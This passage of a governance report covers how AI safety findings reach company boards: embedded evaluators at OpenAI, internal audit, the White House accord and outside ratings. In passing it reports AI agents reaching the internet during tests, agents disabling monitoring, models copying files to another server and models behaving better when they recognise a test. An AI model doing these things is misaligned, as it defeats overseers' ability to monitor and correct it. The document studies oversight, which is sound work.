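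Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks the terms are a retreat from that promise. OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, and Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

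Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, who may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

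These rules at least address one of the dismissed researchers' complaints, because employees can now find out whether they are allowed to speak to Apollo. The requirement for confirmation also guards against publishing office rumours as fact, and the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 would have benefited from a similar check on what Murati and Sutskever told them. But an employee who wants to raise a concern without managers knowing cannot do so through Apollo, and would have to use the anonymous channel or go to the authorities.

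Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". The Hugging Face incident supports her point. The most important early warning came from a team that had watched an agent get online in May, and an assessor with only the July test records might never have known to look for that team. OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

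Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how Transluce can settle disagreements with OpenAI. From early December, Transluce staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's tests detect problems such as deception. They can ask for more access during that time, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce first raises any dispute about access or redactions with its contact at OpenAI. It can then take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and the SSC and, if it remains unresolved, directly to the SSC.

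This gives the committee the kind of independent channel it previously seemed to lack, since directors would hear about the dispute from the people whom executives had refused. Transluce is well placed to use it because it takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot and so has no fee to lose. However, it hopes to return for a broader assessment in early 2027, and OpenAI must approve the staff it sends. Transluce will also publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

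The committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. This is especially valuable for models that OpenAI uses only internally, because Transluce may examine at least one of them but may not publish any results about it. OpenAI can also ask for redactions of confidential material in the public report. The findings will give directors evidence that the public cannot see and that executives did not write, unlike the reports directors demand from OpenAI's leadership.

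Goodfire's work is less likely to inform the board. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access, which matters because a company cannot easily direct an outsider towards a problem it has not noticed.

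All of this is more limited than what some researchers had recommended. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue for continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate problems. The assessments would cover at least how the company monitors its internal AI agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and the alignment of models. A six-week visit can establish whether a set of tests is any good, but if a team sees something like the May warning after the assessors have left, it will again be up to OpenAI's own staff to report it upward.

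## How reporting arrangements are audited and rated

Transluce will spend only six weeks at OpenAI. A company that wants to know year-round whether safety findings reach its directors needs someone permanent to check, and at most large companies that is internal audit's job. Outsiders also assess reporting arrangements, either as hired auditors or by publishing ratings. An auditor can trace a finding through a company's records, but most raters have little to go on except published documents.

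### The case for internal audit

Schuett uses "internal audit" to mean the permanent team that reports to the board, not just any check that a company carries out on itself. The team would look for reasons to doubt an AI developer's safety tests rather than repeat them. Schuett gives several reasons besides the bias of staff who test their own model. The company may never have tested for a particular danger. Laboratory results may not reliably predict what the model does in the world. Most tests also record how a model behaves but not why, so a model that recognised a test could behave well only until the test ended.

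Auditors could help with each of these problems. They could ask how the company chooses its tests and find out what other developers run. They could try to predict later results from earlier ones, which would show executives how far to trust the tests, and sit in on the meetings where staff discuss results to challenge convenient interpretations. Auditors with enough technical skill could test a model for deception themselves.

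Auditors could also check whether the company follows its safety framework. Pausing a model is extremely expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to decide that the safeguards are good enough, and may treat the framework as a list of boxes to tick. When Schuett wrote in 2024, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all contained commitments to pause. Anthropic has since replaced much of its commitment with a judgement by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. An auditor can establish what evidence the two considered, but will find it much harder to show that they broke a rule.

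Studies from other industries link internal audit to stronger controls, less fraud and better financial results. These findings are encouraging, but like those on bank risk officers, they may partly reflect that well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. Nobody has comparable evidence from AI developers. In 2024 Schuett thought none of them had an internal audit team. Alphabet has one, as large listed companies generally do, but that doesn't mean its auditors examine Google DeepMind's safety tests.

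The first of three objections Schuett considers is that auditors slow everyone down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have added weeks or months. He replies that a delay can be in the company's own interest, citing the $100 billion in market value Alphabet lost after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This is not a very good example for safety, because Bard's mistakes hurt Alphabet's shareholders, while a dangerous model could mostly hurt other people. A company could therefore rationally skip the delay.

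Another objection is that senior management could capture the audit team, a risk Schuett would counter with outside auditors and independent testers. He also concedes that the team's quality depends on its members, and that few people understand both auditing and AI. He suggests that developers teach some auditors about AI and some AI specialists to audit.

More checking can also leave directors worse informed if nobody coordinates it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may soon hear from several outside assessors as well as from executives, each with their own terms and their own idea of a serious problem. Schuett warns of "assurance fatigue", and of a board that believes its safety framework is effective without knowing that the company never implemented parts of it. He wants the checkers to use the same terms and, where possible, submit a joint report. An internal audit team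 is well placed to organise this because it stays at the company after the outside assessors leave.

### What to audit, how often and with whose staff

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) sort audits into three levels.

| Level | What the auditors examine | How fast their findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
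| Model | Whether tests reveal what a model can do, and whether its safeguards hold | Fast | High |
| System | Whether the company can detect and contain a problem in live operation | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Whether the right people get the right information and have the authority to act | Slowest | Low |

A reporting line belongs to the governance level, which is the cheapest to audit because the work is mostly interviews and reading. But the paperwork can be in order when the technical work is not. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, but it had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. In the invented case of the model that took over a power network, an auditor who read only the papers would find that each level had received a report and passed one on. The auditor would have to open the test logs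 to discover that five interrupted attempts had been left out along the way.

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Its own auditors know how the work is done and can see secrets without the company having to share them externally. But outsiders may doubt their independence, and an auditor recruited from the safety team may end up checking controls they designed. An outside firm can start sooner and looks more independent, but it has to receive sensitive material and has a conflict of interest if it also sells consulting to the company. Companies can change their arrangements as they grow. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, then shared the work with outsiders, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

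Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house head of audit who can call on outside specialists. One of their examples is a review by METR, an independent evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions, and did not directly inspect most of the sensitive evidence behind them. This approach protects secrets and can work well for a technical argument, but it would be a poor way to audit a reporting line because the auditor would rely on the company to disclose anything it had left out.

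**Frequency.** Across industries, auditors typically review high-risk areas every year and low-risk ones every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so a company might release three between yearly audits. They think a yearly review suits governance, which changes slowly, and suggest extra audits of fast-moving areas after an incident. Software could also check some controls continuously, for instance by flagging any serious alert that nobody had acknowledged within an hour. Someone would still have to check the software, because agents inside OpenAI have already disabled some of the company's monitoring.

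Auditors can also carry out an unplanned review in six to eight weeks, which is quick for an audit. If OpenAI had ordered one on May 26, 2026, when a team saw an agent reach the internet, the auditors would have finished between July 7, the day the tests resumed, and July 21, the day OpenAI told the public about the attack on Hugging Face. An audit can find out why warnings aren't passed on, but in an emergency a company needs a much faster way to pass on the warning itself.

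Internal auditors normally have unrestricted access to the information they need. At an AI developer, that could include the files that make up a model, and a leak could be catastrophic. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information. Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, carries little risk, and they see no good reason to withhold it. Information about procedures is somewhat more sensitive. Operational information, which includes interviews and incident records, shows whether staff follow the procedures. Technical information, such as logs and the models themselves, is the most dangerous to share.

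A company can limit the danger without refusing access. OpenAI let Apollo Research study the written reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini, for a set period and with a cap on how much it could request. Where even that is too risky, auditors can offer only "limited assurance" and should explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions. Directors ought to read that explanation first, because an auditor who saw the policies but no incident records can tell them that the reporting line is well designed but not whether anyone uses it.

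### An invented audit of ten findings

Suppose the company in the power-network case appoints a head of internal audit, who decides to check the reporting line.

The auditors have to collect findings directly from the teams, because a sample taken from the board's papers would include only findings that had reached the board. They gather a year's test reports, monitoring alerts and incident records, then pick the five findings that testers had considered most serious and five more at random. Managers have no say in the choice, and the auditors copy the records before telling anyone which ones they have picked.

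For each finding, auditors look for every later document that mentions it and record who sent and received the document, and when. They measure delays from when someone first recorded the finding, because measuring from when a manager first called it serious would hide any delay in recognising the danger. If the records stop, the auditors ask the last person who had the finding what they did with it, and talk to the original tester without a manager present.

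They then compare the board paper with the original record, looking for five facts: the result (including the number of attempts), any weakness in the test, how close the model came to a danger threshold, any disagreement among staff, and what the company did in response. In this example, the original records contain all five facts for every finding that reached the committee.

| Finding | Days to the chief executive | Days to the board's safety committee | Facts in the board paper, of 5 |
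|---|---|---|---|
| Model takes over a copied power network | 9 | 44 | 1 |
| Model gives useful help in a biological weapons test | 6 | 31 | 3 |
| Safety filter fails in one language | 15 | 58 | 2 |
| Agent reaches the internet during a test | Stopped at the team lead | – | – |
| Model copies files to another server | 3 | 38 | 4 |
| Model behaves better when it recognises a test | 21 | Never sent | – |
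| Employee keeps access to a model after changing teams | Stopped at a security manager | – | – |
| Outside evaluator disputes a score | 11 | 40 | 2 |
| Customer finds a way around a safeguard | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Team tests an out-of-date version of a model | Stopped at the review group | – | – |

Seven findings reached the chief executive, in a median of 9 days, and six reached the committee, in a median of 39 days. Most of the delay came after the chief executive knew, because the chief executive's office saved findings for the committee's next scheduled meeting. The exception was the finding about the customer's way around the safeguard, which reached the committee in 12 days because a journalist had asked about it and the chief executive phoned the chair.

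Two of the four findings that never reached the committee should have. One was the agent that got online, which the team lead had taken for a configuration mistake. The other was the model that behaved better under test, which casts doubt on other results. The chief executive had asked for more research on it, but the subject never came up again. Directors didn't need to hear about the other two findings, because the team that tested the wrong version repeated the test and got the same result, and the security manager removed the employee's access within an hour.

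The six board papers contained 16 of the 30 facts. All six described what the company had done in response, four gave the result, and three explained how close the model had come to a threshold. Only two mentioned a weakness in the test, and one mentioned that staff had disagreed. Nobody would notice this pattern from reading one paper, and the people who wrote the papers may not have noticed it either.

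Gomez and colleagues set out a format for reporting a problem like this, with a risk rating, the likely effect, a recommendation, management's response and a named person to fix it. The auditors might rate the missing disagreements as a high risk and recommend that the original tester sign off a one-page summary, that dissenting views go to the committee in the dissenters' own words, and that directors receive serious findings in writing within two days. Six months later they would repeat the exercise with new findings.

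By tracing ten findings, auditors can expose a bad reporting line but cannot prove that one is good. If the company wrongly suppressed one finding in ten, a random sample of ten would miss the problem about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). The auditors would need 29 findings for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. They also cannot trace a finding that nobody wrote down or whose records are gone. In an illustrative audit report by Gomez and colleagues, a company deleted conversation records on its normal schedule before anyone had investigated an incident. OpenAI similarly lost evidence in July, when responders unknowingly erased the agents' message board.

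The auditors should also check what the committee did with each finding. Boeing's directors heard for years about wrongly certified work, but the problem continued, so a perfect score for getting reports to the board would have proved little. Judging the directors is awkward for internal auditors, because the board appoints them and can dismiss them. A company would do better to have an outside firm do it.

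### The White House accord

Several developers should soon have outside auditors. On September 29, 2026, the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Microsoft is not among the six companies. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

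*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. First, companies should have controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into systems without permission. An internal team should check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. Finally, an independent board committee should oversee this work and make sure the company deals with the findings.

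That committee is supposed to receive reports from the internal and external auditors and from the teams that run the controls. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, similarly said that boards would independently review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). On paper, six competing companies have agreed to have audit findings reported to their boards. They have not promised the same for ordinary test results, which could still reach directors through the chief executive.

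The accord originally had no dates, but the White House published some on December 3, after its AI task force met with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. SpaceX now appears in place of xAI, which it owns.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
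| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of directors to check compliance |

The order is odd because an auditor who starts work on December 31 may have to wait a month for the standards to check against. Audits have no completion deadline, so the committee could meet in January before the auditor has found anything. At that first meeting, directors might be able to confirm only that the company has a team, an auditor and some standards. The company has also promised only to "aim" for the meeting.

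It is also unclear how much the auditor will examine. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes an auditor "to monitor model safety", while the accord calls for an assessment of whether the controls are working. An auditor could assess the controls without checking whether any finding reached the board, and a company could satisfy the accord with a narrow technical review that did not examine its reporting line.

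Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, which assesses companies' cybersecurity, argues that the accord's bigger gap is that it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps to design a company's controls, agrees to test only some of them and then issues a favourable report. Customers might take the report to mean that all the controls are sound. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships and an independent check on auditors' work.

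Schellman sells AI assessments, so it could gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but the criticism is still fair. Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators and professional auditors have different skills, and that neither group is automatically qualified to judge everything. For a reporting line, the terms of the auditor's appointment matter at least as much as qualifications. An auditor who reports to the committee but depends on the chief executive to renew the contract is in much the same position as a bank risk officer whose pay the chief executive sets. The companies could solve this by having the committee choose the auditor, approve the fee and meet the auditor alone.

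The board committee could be the biggest change for Google. In June 2026 Alphabet's directors opposed giving its Audit Committee formal oversight of AI. Less than four months later, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed an accord that calls for a committee. Alphabet could give the work to its existing risk committee. OpenAI has the SSC, and Anthropic could form a committee from the directors chosen by its Long-Term Benefit Trust. At Meta, a committee can insist on hearing the auditor, but it can do little if Zuckerberg disagrees with it, because he has voting control.

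The accord creates no new legal requirements, so nobody can fine a company for breaking it. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until then, a developer that advertised an independent audit but restricted what the auditor could see might be accused of misleading the public, as OpenAI already has been in California.

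### What outside ratings measure

In 2023, before anyone rated AI developers on their reporting lines, Schuett and several colleagues surveyed experts on what good practice would look like. They contacted 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. The survey listed 50 things that developers might do, including having a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team that reports to the board. On average, respondents agreed with all 50. Support was strongest, at 98 per cent, for practices such as testing for dangerous capabilities and having outsiders audit models.

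The survey helped establish a list of expectations, but the experts agreed with everything on the list without choosing between its items. Their answers would therefore be of little help to a company that had money for either an internal audit team or more safety testers. The answers were also opinions about arrangements that few AI developers had tried.

Two nonprofits have since scored companies against such expectations. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger limits on AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts give companies letter grades. Its governance section covers a company's legal structure and whistleblowing policy. SaferAI gives percentage scores to companies' risk management, based mainly on their published safety frameworks. Its governance criteria include an executive risk officer, internal audit, board oversight and procedures for escalating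 incidents. The table shows overall results from 2025, which cover many subjects besides reporting lines.

| Company | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% |
| Meta | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | 18% |

The raters agree that Anthropic and OpenAI did best and that no company did well. They disagree about Google DeepMind, which is clearly ahead of Meta in one column and slightly behind it in the other. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a panel that considers a company's whole record can credit work that the company's safety framework leaves out. Neither number shows whether Google's reporting line is better than Meta's.

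Companies' 2025 grades are also partly based on documents that they no longer use. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, Google revised its framework in April, and OpenAI published a second framework in May.

Outdated information is easier to fix than a shortage of evidence. A rater can see whether a company has published an escalation procedure but usually can't see whether anyone followed it when it was needed. A rater who relied on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* could err in either direction. The framework omits the SSC's power to halt a release, so the rater would give the company too little credit. The rater could also give the company too much credit for the framework's formal review process, which largely did not apply to the experimental model behind the Hugging Face attack.

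Companies also choose what raters see, and can answer a questionnaire fully, partly or not at all. A developer that publishes its whistleblowing policy lets critics find flaws in it, while one that keeps its policy private loses marks for secrecy but avoids criticism of specific flaws. Raters should penalise silence, but they then have to guess whether the unpublished procedure is good or bad. Once companies care about their scores, some may also add a paragraph about escalation to a framework without changing what staff do.

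No one has shown that a high score predicts fewer incidents. Mascellino notes that in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed tests in which models reached outside systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic had the best grades in the table. This is discouraging, but it does not prove the grades wrong, because a company that runs more tests and reports its failures will appear to have more incidents than one that does neither. Five companies and so few known incidents provide too little data to separate these explanations statistically. Even with hundreds of observations, the bank researchers gave their highest score to Wells Fargo, despite its unauthorised accounts.

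Raters could learn much more about reporting lines if companies published a few results from audits like the invented one, such as how many days serious findings took to reach the board's committee, how many never reached it, and how often the board paper mentioned disagreement. None of those figures would help anyone build a weapon, and the auditors hired under the accord could verify them. The auditors would also need to count the findings that staff recorded each year, because the easiest way for a company to improve its figures would be to record fewer findings.
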